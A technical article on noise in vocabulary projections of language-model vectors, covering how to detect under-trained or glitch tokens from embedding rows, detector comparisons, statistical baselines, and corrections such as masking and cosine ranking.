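The ratio R is F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is how often the token occurs on its own in the tokenized text and F₂ is how often longer tokens built from it occur. With the OpenWebText counts for " practition" (13), " practitioner" (9,942) and " practitioners" (14,646), R is 13 / 24,601, or about 0.0005. Using a low ratio as the only condition would also flag useful pieces like "re" and "import", which occur inside many longer tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore add a second condition based on the entropy of the neighbouring tokens, which measures how varied they are. The fragment " includ" has low entropy because one of a few endings nearly always follows it, while "re" can precede almost anything. They flag a token if R is below 0.25 and the smaller of its left and right entropies is below 4.

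Tokenizers in the format of OpenAI's tiktoken library do not store which two pieces formed a token, so several pairs could have formed the same token. Sun and colleagues use stricter cutoffs of 0.05 and 3.5 for these tokenizers. In Llama 3, 12,737 of the 98,102 Latin-alphabet entries fall below the ratio cutoff, and 7,966 of those also meet the entropy condition.

That number far overestimates how many tokens are under-trained, because a token with a ratio of 0.1 may still occur a million times on its own. The effect on behaviour is also small. When Sun and colleagues misspelled words in questions so that the text contained these leftovers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 1.78 points out of 100. With the leftovers removed from the tokenizer, it fell by 0.82 points.

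For token lists, F₁ is more useful than the ratio because it approximates how often the token is the right answer in training, which shapes its output row. But the text used for counting has to resemble the training data. Sun and colleagues counted in C4, a collection of English web pages, where a token from program code can look rarer than it was in training. The sample also has to be large. If a token never occurs in a random sample of N tokens, its true frequency is probably below 3/N. With a sample of one billion tokens, that limit is three per billion, so the token could still have occurred about 45,000 times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. A zero count in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a token is under-trained, and the rows themselves are a better guide.

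### Measuring the rows

For models with separate input and output matrices, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of their input row e_t, shortest first:

length(t) = ‖e_t‖

Input rows that training never uses are usually short, so the measure needs no known examples of unused tokens.

With tied embeddings it doesn't work, because the shared row also receives updates as an output. Here Land and Bartolo use the shared untrained direction. They average the rows of tokens that are known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and rank all tokens by their cosine distance to it:

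distance(t) = 1 − (w_t · u) / (‖w_t‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as u, 1 for a perpendicular row and 2 for an opposite one. Suppose two reserved tokens have the rows (−0.9, −0.6, 0.1) and (−1.1, −0.4, −0.1), so u = (−1.0, −0.5, 0). A suspect with the row (−0.4, −0.2, 0.1) then has a distance of 0.02, while the row (1.5, 0.5, 0), which belonged to " piano" in the toy model, has a distance of 1.99. The suspect's row is less than half as long as u, but the cosine does not depend on length.

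The result depends on the choice of reference tokens. The bytes F5 to FF (hexadecimal), which never occur in valid UTF-8, are a convenient set, and reserved entries usually work too. It makes sense to compare the reference rows with one another first and drop any that point in a different direction from the rest, because a marker thought to be unused may have appeared in the training text. Padding rows are suitable only if the training code included them in the softmax. Otherwise training did not push them away from the final vectors, and they still point in their random starting directions.

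In some models, especially Gemma, the rows of all tokens are very similar, which squeezes the cosine distances into a narrow range. Land and Bartolo tried two corrections, subtracting the mean row and removing the first principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most. In Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens with the plain distance, 3,310 after subtracting the mean and 2,889 after removing the component. In GPT-2 Medium, they confirmed 49 with each of the three versions. Neither correction was consistently better, probably because the method uses only the order of the distances, which squeezing does not change.

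### Asking the model to repeat a token

Neither measure has a natural cutoff, so Land and Bartolo test the 2 percent of tokens that rank as most suspicious. They leave out unreachable entries and partial characters, for which they could not build prompts automatically.

Land and Bartolo put each token into three prompts that should make the model almost certain to repeat it. The first describes a device that copies its input and shows many examples with the token. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the string being asked about. The third repeats the token over and over. The model continues each prompt by three tokens. They record the highest probability the model gives to the tested token at any point, and count the token as confirmed as under-trained if that probability stays below 1 percent.

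Land and Bartolo checked the whole procedure on OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. All the row measures correlated strongly with these counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, it confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the most suspicious 2 percent, or 993 tokens, confirmed 175 of those 191, or 92 percent.

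The cutoff works less well for Zephyr-beta, a chat model. In an earlier version of the paper, reposted as *How Many Glitch Tokens Hide in Popular LLMs?*, the full test confirmed 137 of 31,747 tokens, but the top 2 percent contained only 76 of those 137, or 55 percent.

The number of confirmed tokens also varies widely between models. The following counts are from 2024. Land and Bartolo's public code repository has reports on more models.

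| Model | Vocabulary | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | tied | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | separate | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | separate | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | separate | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | separate | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Command R | 255,029 | tied | 5,012 | 306 | 6% |
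| Command R+ | 255,029 | tied | 5,012 | 75 | 1% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |

When most of the tested tokens fail, as in Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B, the cutoff probably came too early and missed under-trained tokens further down the ranking. The remedy is to keep testing until hardly any token fails. In most models a histogram of the measure also helps, because the under-trained tokens form a separate peak near zero and the cutoff can go in the gap between the peaks.

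Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, although the two have the same vocabulary. Command R and Command R+ differ by the same factor. The test therefore depends on how well a model can copy an unfamiliar string as well as on how often the token occurred in training. A well-trained token can fail because the model translates it or drops its leading space, and an under-trained token can pass because the prompts repeat it so many times. Land and Bartolo found that some tokens that passed still caused faulty behaviour elsewhere.

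A model can have many untrained rows even when few of its tokens are confirmed as under-trained. Only 6 tokens were confirmed in AI21's Jamba, but its vocabulary includes 1,542 untrained special entries. The count for Command R leaves out its 1,400 emoji entries. All of these entries have a row in the output matrix, so they can appear in a token list like any other token. A mask should therefore start from the tokens suspected in the first step, not just the confirmed ones.

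### Detectors that search for misbehaviour

Other detectors also look for tokens that a model mishandles, but most rely more on the model's behaviour. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which is based on the observation that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding matrix. GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, splits the network into clusters and tests 5 percent of the tokens in each cluster. It keeps the clusters in which it finds glitch tokens and divides them again, repeating this until a round removes nothing.

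On eight open models, 99.4 percent of the tokens GlitchHunter flagged were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' definition, and it found 63 percent of all such tokens. It took about 73 minutes on average, compared with six hours for testing the full vocabulary. GlitchHunter can easily miss a glitch token that lies apart from the others, which may explain much of the 37 percent it did not find.

Like the definition in *GlitchPatch*, Li and colleagues' definition of a glitch token is too broad for finding under-trained tokens, because it also covers tokens that the model can repeat but can't spell or give the length of. The recall figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base model. Li and colleagues also found that their glitch tokens made up between 2 and 3.4 percent of all tokens on average in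 three collections of instructions and chats, which is too frequent for them all to be rare in training. Masking them would remove ordinary, informative tokens from the lists.

GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t and computes the entropy H(t) of the predicted probabilities at the point where the token should appear. The gradient of this entropy with respect to the token's input row e_t gives an estimate for a nearby token s:

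H(s) ≈ H(t) + ∇H(t) · (e_s − e_t)

GlitchMiner estimates the entropy for the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts. The search requires the model's weights, its gradients and thousands of queries. It can miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another, because the entropy is then low.

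Wu and colleagues compared the detectors by counting the glitch tokens among each one's first 2,000 candidates. Averaged over ten models, GlitchMiner found 980, Land and Bartolo's row measures 886 and GlitchHunter 93. The order varies by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the row measures had found more after 1,000 candidates (664 to 568), but GlitchMiner had found more after 2,000 (1,164 to 935). In Qwen2.5 7B, the row measures found slightly more (1,893 to 1,839). GlitchHunter's result is hard to reconcile with the 63 percent that Li and colleagues report. However, the two studies use different definitions and mostly different models, and GlitchHunter returns clusters instead of a ranking.

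A fourth detector, GlitchProber, uses the activity inside the model while the model processes a token. According to Wu and colleagues, GlitchProber compresses the hidden states and attention outputs to fewer dimensions, then trains a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. They left it out of their comparison because it first needs labelled glitch tokens from the same model.

The gain from 886 to 980 matters little to someone cleaning up a token list. GlitchHunter, GlitchMiner and GlitchProber all start from what happens when the model reads a token, but a projection doesn't use the token's input row.

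### When the input row and the output row disagree

Land and Bartolo found that Jamba's start-of-text marker had clearly been part of the training data, yet the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸. The model reads this marker but never has to predict it. A test based on the length of the marker's input row would therefore not flag it as under-trained, even though its untrained output row can distort a projection.

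*What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (Finke, 2025) measured the length of every row in the embedding matrix of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. About 936 rows have a length near 2, far shorter than the rest. They belong to reserved entries, bytes that never occur alone, and one odd five-byte sequence. Phrases from gambling and adult websites have some of the longest rows, although Finke expected the vocabulary's many Chinese spam phrases to have short ones. OpenAI's models recognized some of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows when asked to translate them, but failed on many others.

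Finke leaves the cause open, but Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could explain it. A token that never occurs would then have a short input row, and one that occurs a few times could have a very long one. A commenter on the post warned that many things affect row length and asked whether gpt-oss ties its embeddings. If it does, the argument from weight decay would not apply.

Measurements on the output matrix answer that question. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes the Weighted Projection Score as a detector that never runs the model. It uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites the unembedding matrix as a product of three matrices, U, S and V transposed. S contains the singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, and U contains each token's share in them. The score is

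WPS(t) = Σ_k S_k |U_tk|

and tokens with low scores are suspects. Miyashita describes them as tokens whose rows point in directions of little weight. The arithmetic is simpler than that. S_k U_tk is the k-th coordinate of the token's output row after a rotation, so the score adds up the absolute values of the row's coordinates. It is therefore another measure of row length. It can't be smaller than the ordinary length ‖w_t‖ or larger than √d times that length, where d is the number of coordinates, and ‖w_t‖ gives much the same ranking without any decomposition.

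In the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, the reserved entries score about 0.63, against an average of 9.95, so their output rows are at most 0.63 long. Their input rows are about 2 long, which means the two matrices differ and gpt-oss does not tie its embeddings. A dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases has the next-lowest scores, about 0.87, along with a token for a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token. In gpt-oss, tokens of the same kind can have some of the longest input rows and some of the shortest output rows, so a ranking by input length puts them at the wrong end.

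Miyashita flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average. This yields 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss (4.9 percent of the vocabulary), 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.9 percent) and 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.2 percent). If the scores followed a normal distribution, the rule would flag 2.3 percent of any vocabulary, even one with no under-trained tokens, so the total for Gemma is weak evidence of under-training. The lowest scores in Gemma mostly belong to control characters and to single characters that Miyashita takes for redundant entries. These may never cause problems as inputs, but they can still take up places in a token list. Miyashita did not test the score against known glitch tokens, so its error rates are unknown.

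The score's main weakness for this purpose is that it finds only short rows. Some glitch tokens in GPT-2 small have very long rows. These tokens are the most likely to reach the top of a list by chance, but the score would rank them as the least suspicious.

### Choosing an indicator

For a projection, the output matrix is the one to measure, even in models with separate matrices. Little seems to be lost by this. Land and Bartolo applied both kinds of measure to two such models and checked the suspects with the repetition test. The cosine distance on output rows led to 63 confirmed tokens in Mistral 7B and 177 in OLMo v1.7, while input length led to 53 and 175. (Their overview of all models lists 178 for OLMo.)

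| Model | Indicator for a token list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings (GPT-2, Gemma, Command R) | cosine distance to known unused rows | misses under-trained rows that point elsewhere, as some in GPT-2 small may |
| Separate matrices, weight decay on all input rows (OLMo v1.7) | the same distance on output rows, with input length as a cross-check | input length misses tokens that the model reads but never has to predict |
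| Separate matrices, weight decay only on rows in use (GPT-NeoX, Pythia) | the same, with input length for ranking only | unused input rows are short but not near zero, so the cutoff is less clear |
| Separate matrices, no weight decay on input rows (OLMo v1) | cosine distance on output rows | input length is no help as a cross-check |
| Separate matrices, with a constant per token in the last layer (GPT-J, Phi-2) | input length, together with the constants | training can lower a token's score through the constant, which leaves less of a trace in the row |

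Developers rarely document their weight decay in enough detail to place a model in this table. Marin, an open project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's tokenizer, is an exception. Its developers report that they applied no weight decay to the input embeddings, so the length of a token's input embedding may be a poor guide to under-training in Marin's model, even if it works for Llama 3.

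Cosine distance is unreliable for output rows close to zero, because their direction can depend on small leftovers from training. Row length is a better indicator for these, and in gpt-oss it separates them clearly. Plotting length against cosine distance for all output rows covers both cases. Marking reserved entries and impossible bytes on the plot shows where untrained tokens lie in this model, and any unmarked tokens among them are the next to check.

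Such a plot can't show that a token was rare in training. A legitimate but unusual word can have a short row, and tokens that developers added late can form their own cluster, as they do in Rakuten 7B, a Japanese extension of Mistral's model. If the training text or a good substitute is available, counting how often the token is the correct next token can settle many of these cases. Tokens that remain doubtful are best kept on a separate list, because a token masked by mistake could have described the vector correctly.

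## Measuring how much of a token list is noise

A researcher who has a list of a model's under-trained tokens can count them in a top-k list with a few lines of code. Whether that count is high depends on the projection's noise floor. Researchers can measure the floor with several kinds of baseline vectors, which expose different faults.

Baseline vectors have to go through the same steps as the real ones, because a difference in normalization alone can change the lists. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) projected vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B. Each vector was the average activation on stories about one emotion minus the average over all emotions. Projecting the vectors directly gave readable but noisy lists. Applying the model's final normalization before projecting, which multiplies some coordinates by up to about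 82, filled the list for "sad" with fragments and put fragments at the top of the lists for "afraid" and "surprised". TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, merges the normalization's gain into the unembedding matrix by default, so the same line of code can compute two different projections depending on this setting.

### Random vectors

The simplest baseline is a set of random vectors, with each coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. A token that keeps appearing in the lists for these vectors probably has a long row, and tokens that keep appearing together probably have rows that share a direction.

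Random vectors can miss faults caused by properties that real activations share. For example, few random vectors have the large component along the rows' common direction that brings near-zero rows to the top of the list.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, projected the output weights of single neurons onto the vocabulary and had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens. As a baseline, they did the same with random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16 percent for the random vectors. In WikiLM, which has a vocabulary of whole words, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 percent.

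The gap is good evidence that the neurons' lists carry information. But people also find patterns in random lists of 30 tokens, and those patterns depend on the vocabulary. All the patterns in WikiLM's random lists were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. The floor is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten random vectors. Geva and colleagues also did not count under-trained tokens.

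A random baseline can also make a result look better. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for each emotion vector's strongest responses, and 51.5 percent of these peaks fell on numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words. For 200 random directions, the share was higher, at 66.0 percent. These figures concern positions in text rather than token lists, but the same reasoning applies to both.

### Random vectors with the covariance of real activations

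Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Their covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. With Σ and the mean activation μ estimated from many texts at one layer, a matched random vector is

v = μ + Lz

where z has independent standard normal coordinates and L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. Over many draws, the score of token t has

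mean = w_t · μ and variance = w_tᵀ Σ w_t

A long row now helps a token only if the row points in a direction along which activations vary. This baseline can therefore be used to identify tokens that rank high because of the layer's general statistics, including its outlier dimensions.

Whether to include μ depends on the vector under study. Suppose an under-trained token scores −6 on the mean activation, with a spread of 1. It will almost never reach the top of a list for a single activation. But the mean cancels out in the difference between two activations, so the token's score there averages zero with a spread of 1.4, and its low mean no longer keeps it off the list. The baseline for a difference vector therefore needs to be made from differences between activations.

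Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Wes Gurnee had earlier found that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than an equally large step in a random direction did, and the reconstruction errors came to be described as pathological. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with steps along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors. These steps generally had an effect closer to that of the reconstructions, and in layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same. Much of the apparent pathology had come from a baseline that was too weak. The experiment measured changes in the model's output, so it doesn't show how much the choice of baseline would matter for token lists.

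Covariance captures only part of what makes an activation realistic. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), synthetic vectors built from autoencoder features were more realistic when their statistics and geometry matched those of real activations. But they still lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the model's output.

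### The zero vector

A vector of zeros contains no information, so its token list depends only on constants in the projection. In GPT-2, each token's score is just the term w_t · β from the final normalization. In models such as Gemma, whose normalization only rescales, every token scores zero and the order is arbitrary, unless the last layer adds a constant for each token. In a tuned lens, the zero vector produces the token list for the constant b_ℓ.

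Very short vectors can give the same token list as the zero vector. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) found this in *Backward Lens* when they projected gradients, the changes that a training step would make to a model's weights. They computed a step that would make GPT-2 Medium continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", and examined the 4,096 gradient vectors of one matrix in layer 14. The table gives examples. Its second column is calculated from GPT-2's settings and is not in the paper.

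| Length of the vector | Strength left after normalization | Highest-scoring tokens | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | about 100% | "Paris", "Paris", "Marse" | "ufact", "Logged", "otomy" |
| 0.033 | 31% | "ufact", "Gerr", "sheriff" | "Paris", "Paris", "ienne" |
| 0.001 | 1% | comma, "the", "and" | "VIDIA", "advertisement", "Dialogue" |
| 0 | 0% | comma, "the", "and" | "VIDIA", "advertisement", "Companies" |

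Normalization doesn't bring such short vectors up to the standard size, because GPT-2 divides by √(variance + ε), where ε = 0.00001 prevents division by zero. A vector of length 0.001 with 1,024 coordinates has a variance of about 10⁻⁹, ten thousand times smaller than ε. Dividing it by about √ε leaves it at 1 percent of the standard size, so β determines the ranking.

Katz and colleagues read the lowest-scoring tokens, at the bottom of the list, as the ones a training step promotes, because the step subtracts the gradient. A gradient close to zero would then seem to promote "VIDIA". They attribute such unclear tokens in their results to vectors of almost zero length.

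Katz and colleagues' remedy, the normalized logit lens, rescales each vector to a standard length before applying the lens. If that length is 1, the variance in GPT-2 Medium is about a hundred times larger than ε, and the problem disappears. After rescaling, more of the projections gave tokens related to "Paris" and fewer gave "VIDIA". In GPT-2 XL, an edit towards "music" also became easier to read. However, rescaling hides that a very short gradient barely changes the model, so they still show the original lengths as colours. Rescaling also can't help with vectors that are exactly zero, such as the last layer's gradients at every position except the final one.

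### Real vectors from unrelated texts

The most demanding of these baselines uses activations from the same layer and the same kind of position, such as the last token of a prompt, but from texts on other subjects. It preserves everything those activations have in common, including structure that a covariance matrix doesn't capture. If a token appears in the lists for all three of a recipe, a court ruling and a football report, it is poor evidence about any one of them. For a direction from the weights, the equivalent baseline is a sample of other neurons or features from the same layer.

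The baseline has to pool many unrelated texts because each has its own content. A token that recurs across them can still be correct every time, as " the" often is, so the baseline shows which tokens are uninformative about the particular text, but not whether they are noise.

Comparing subjects is especially useful when a study counts words that fit a hypothesis. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares the top 100 tokens with word sets for particular hidden behaviours. For a behaviour involving German cities, the list contained 12 matches, including "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH". But German, Chinese and Japanese terms were common across the top-100 lists, so some of the 12 might have appeared anyway. Counting matches for the German word set in the other behaviours' lists would show how many.

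### Randomizing the model

Instead of replacing the vector, a researcher can replace the model with one that has learned nothing and run the whole analysis again. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four variants:

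- the model at the start of training
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embedding and unembedding matrices
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for each variant and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The model then received texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

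In Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three randomized models overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider at the smallest model sizes. A random network still gives every token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to one word, such as "trainers" or "small", and these are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomized ones, a difference that was largely not visible in the explanation scores alone.

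These scores show that an analysis can yield convincing explanations even when there is no learned computation to explain. They don't show that features of trained models are meaningless, and they measure explanations based on text, not token lists. For token lists, the variant with the original embedding and unembedding matrices would be the most useful baseline, because it keeps the under-trained rows and removes what the layers in between have learned.

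### Enrichment

Enrichment compares the share of under-trained tokens in a list with their share in the vocabulary. If m of the top k tokens are under-trained, and the vocabulary has U under-trained tokens out of V, then

enrichment = (m / k) / (U / V)

Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens among Gemma 2B's 256,000, or 1.23 percent. A top-20 list should therefore contain an average of 20 × 0.0123 = 0.25 of them by chance. If a list contains five, they make up 25 percent of it, which is about 20 times the 1.23 percent expected by chance. This ratio is the list's enrichment.

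If the 20 tokens in a list were independent draws from the vocabulary, the number of under-trained tokens would follow a binomial distribution. About 78 percent of lists would contain no under-trained token, and 2.5 percent would contain two or more. About 4 lists in a million would contain five or more.

That last figure is a useful reference point, but not a proper significance test, because the rows of under-trained tokens tend to move up and down the ranking together. In the extreme case, they enter a list only as a full block of 20. The average is still 0.25 per list, but 1.2 percent of lists consist entirely of under-trained tokens, so about 12,000 lists in a million contain five or more.

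The figure also depends heavily on the count of under-trained tokens, and 3,161 is probably too low for Gemma 2B. If the true count were twice that, the expected number per list would double to 0.5, but the probability of five or more would rise from 4 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

A better test uses the distribution of counts from one of the baselines. Suppose 30 of 1,000 matched random vectors have five or more under-trained tokens in their lists. A real vector with five is unremarkable, because 3 percent of vectors without relevant information have at least as many. A thousand baseline vectors are too few to establish probabilities much below 1 in 1,000, so a researcher who picks the most striking of 10,000 features needs a larger baseline.

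Comparing baselines also helps locate the cause. If plain random vectors already show high enrichment, the rows are enough to explain it. If only matched random vectors or real activations show it, the cause involves the layer's typical activity. Final-layer vectors from ordinary text should show almost no enrichment, because training lowers these tokens' logits on those vectors. If they show more, the code or the list of under-trained tokens probably contains an error.

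### Repeat rate

A token's repeat rate is the share of lists, taken from many different vectors, in which it appears. Computing it doesn't require knowing which tokens are under-trained. If all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were equally likely to appear, each would be in 20 / 50,257 = 0.04 percent of top-20 lists. A token in 2 percent of the lists appears 50 times as often, and if the vectors are unrelated, it appears largely regardless of the input.

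The measure needs many lists because tokens can reach 2 percent by chance in a small sample. If all tokens were equally likely to appear, nearly 40 would reach 2 percent of 100 lists, which is only two appearances. In 1,000 lists, 2 percent is 20 appearances, and even the most frequent token would typically appear only about five times.

The vectors also have to differ enough from one another for repeated tokens to indicate noise. If a set of neurons all respond to medical text, a high repeat rate for " practition" could be correct. Related vectors can overlap heavily. For 16 of Hollowell's fear-related emotion vectors, the 20 strongest responses of each, 320 in all, fell on only 72 different places in the text.

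A page by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, lists the tokens whose logits one direction inside GPT-2 raises or lowers most at many positions in different texts. " teasp" and "inventoryQuantity" recur in the lists for passages about the comic-book character Dick Grayson, Google's logo and a Supreme Court case. " teasp" is among the most raised tokens at one position and among the most lowered at another. The page gives no repeat rates.

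A token can appear in many lists without being noise. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) counted how often each token was among a model's ten most likely next tokens for 50,000 text fragments. In all five models tested, at least one token appeared in more than a fifth of the lists. The most repeated tokens were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and", and they were often correct. On one collection of texts, Pythia 6.9B's top prediction was correct 39 percent of the time when it was a frequently repeated token, compared with 28 percent for other tokens.

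The repeat rate is therefore most useful alongside evidence from the token's row and training counts. A well-trained token that recurs often is probably a common word, while an under-trained one that does so is a strong candidate for the mask. An under-trained token that appears for only one vector needs a closer look, because training on the few texts that contained it may have made its row meaningful.

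### The share of under-trained tokens in logit-lens output

No study seems to have measured how much of the logit lens's output consists of under-trained tokens. The closest result is in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the top-ranked token at each layer by its frequency in English Wikipedia. Most of the logit lens's top tokens in early layers were outside the 1,000 most frequent, while more than 75 percent of the tuned lens's top tokens in Pythia 6.9B's first layer were among the ten most frequent.

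Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the logit-lens result, but they also make up between 97 and 99 percent of the vocabulary in the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied. Gupta and colleagues consider the size of this group the most likely explanation, since picking tokens at random would produce the same dominance. The group also includes many ordinary words and accounts for 35 to 40 percent of the text in Wikipedia. Measuring the share of under-trained tokens would require identifying them among the same top tokens and comparing their share with a baseline for each layer.

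## Correcting the projection and testing what changes

A researcher can reduce the noise in a token list by leaving tokens out of the ranking, rescaling their rows, or changing the vector before projecting it. Each correction removes something different, so the three can give different lists for the same vector.

This example uses the five-token model from the first section and a vector v = (0.8, 0, 1.4) from a middle layer. It assumes that the average vector at that layer, over many texts, is (0.2, −0.2, 1.6). The table gives each token's score on v, its average score over those texts, the difference between the two, and the cosine similarity between the token's row and v.

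| Token | Score | Average score | Score minus average | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " attRot" | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.78 |
| " piano" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| " the" | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| " river" | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.25 |
| " violin" | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Without a correction, the top two tokens are " attRot" and " piano". Masking " attRot" gives " piano" and " the", ranking by cosine gives " the" and " attRot", and subtracting the average score gives " piano" and " violin". These results come from invented numbers, and with other values subtraction could do worse than masking.

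### Masking tokens

A mask M is a set of tokens that the ranking leaves out:

score′(t) = w_t · v if t is not in M, and −∞ if it is

Masking doesn't change the scores of unmasked tokens. If five of the top 20 tokens are in the mask, the new list keeps the other fifteen and adds the five next-highest-scoring unmasked tokens. This makes masking the easiest correction to check. But noise from tokens outside the mask remains, and a masked token disappears even where it described the vector correctly.

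The tokens that move up can also be weaker evidence than the ones they replace. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested an extreme case on 20 neurons of Gemma 2 2B. They repeatedly collected a neuron's top 50 tokens and masked them, so that the next 50 took their place. A language model described each set, and they checked whether texts that fitted the description activated the neuron more strongly than other texts. Only 10 percent of the descriptions passed, compared with roughly 20 percent for a random baseline. Ordinary masks don't reach that far down the ranking, but a list that has lost most of its original tokens shouldn't be trusted much.

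Avrahamy and colleagues' own method, ROTATE, needs a mask for a different reason. It rotates a neuron's weight vector in search of directions whose token scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values stand out:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A single token can dominate this measure. If 50,000 scores are normally distributed, their kurtosis is about 0, but adding one token 30 standard deviations from the mean raises it to about 15. ROTATE's search often ended at glitch tokens with extremely long or short rows, so the method masks the ones that Land and Bartolo identified. Avrahamy and colleagues give no results without this mask, so its effect on their final descriptions is unknown. Any other method that searches for extreme scores can have the same problem.

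Masking also changes probabilities if the softmax covers only the remaining tokens. If the masked tokens had a total probability of p, every other probability is multiplied by 1 / (1 − p). In the first section's random-vector example, " attRot" had a probability of 0.59, so masking it would make the other four tokens 2.4 times as probable. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026), which studies corrections to a model's logits, masks special and added entries as well as surplus output rows. The paper states that its measurements leave out any loss from probability on the excluded tokens. Such a mask selects tokens by type, so it would not remove an ordinary vocabulary entry like " attRot".

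Some filters hide whole lists. GPT-2 has a built-in bonus or penalty for each token, presumably from the term w_t · β. It is highest for words like " the" and lowest for tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick's blog series on GPT-2, *Patterns and Messages*, prints "(high bias)" in place of any list whose tokens have too large a total bonus or penalty, so readers can at least see that a list is missing. McCormick expects the filter to hide some real matches, for instance in attention heads that detect repetitions of the input word. If the input is " the", a list of very frequent words can be the right answer.

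### Ranking by cosine

The cosine divides each score by the lengths of the row and the vector:

cos(t) = (w_t · v) / (‖w_t‖ ‖v‖)

Since ‖v‖ is the same for every token, only dividing by row length changes the order. For a random vector, every token's cosine has the same spread, so the rare tokens in GPT-2 small that have very long rows no longer reach the top more often than others.

Cosine similarity also gives short rows more weight. The direction of a near-zero row is unreliable, but its cosine counts as much as the cosine for " piano". In the example, " attRot" stays near the top because its row is shorter than the " piano" row (1.12 compared with 1.58). The scores of rows that share a direction also still rise and fall together.

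Row length can carry information too, because it affects the model's next-token predictions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that dividing by length overcorrected in GPT-2 small, so tokens with short rows tended to rank higher. Cosine is therefore better for checking the dot-product ranking than for replacing it. If a token ranks high by dot product but low by cosine, the reason is probably its long row.

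### Why subtracting the mean row has no effect

Many token matrices have a mean row far from zero, and subtracting it looks like a natural correction. But if m is the mean row, the new score is

(w_t − m) · v = w_t · v − m · v

and m · v is the same for every token. In the toy model m is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so every score falls by 0.88. " attRot" still leads with 0.52, followed by " piano" with 0.32 and " the" with 0.22. The probabilities don't change either, because softmax ignores a constant added to all logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removes this component before the analysis for exactly this reason.

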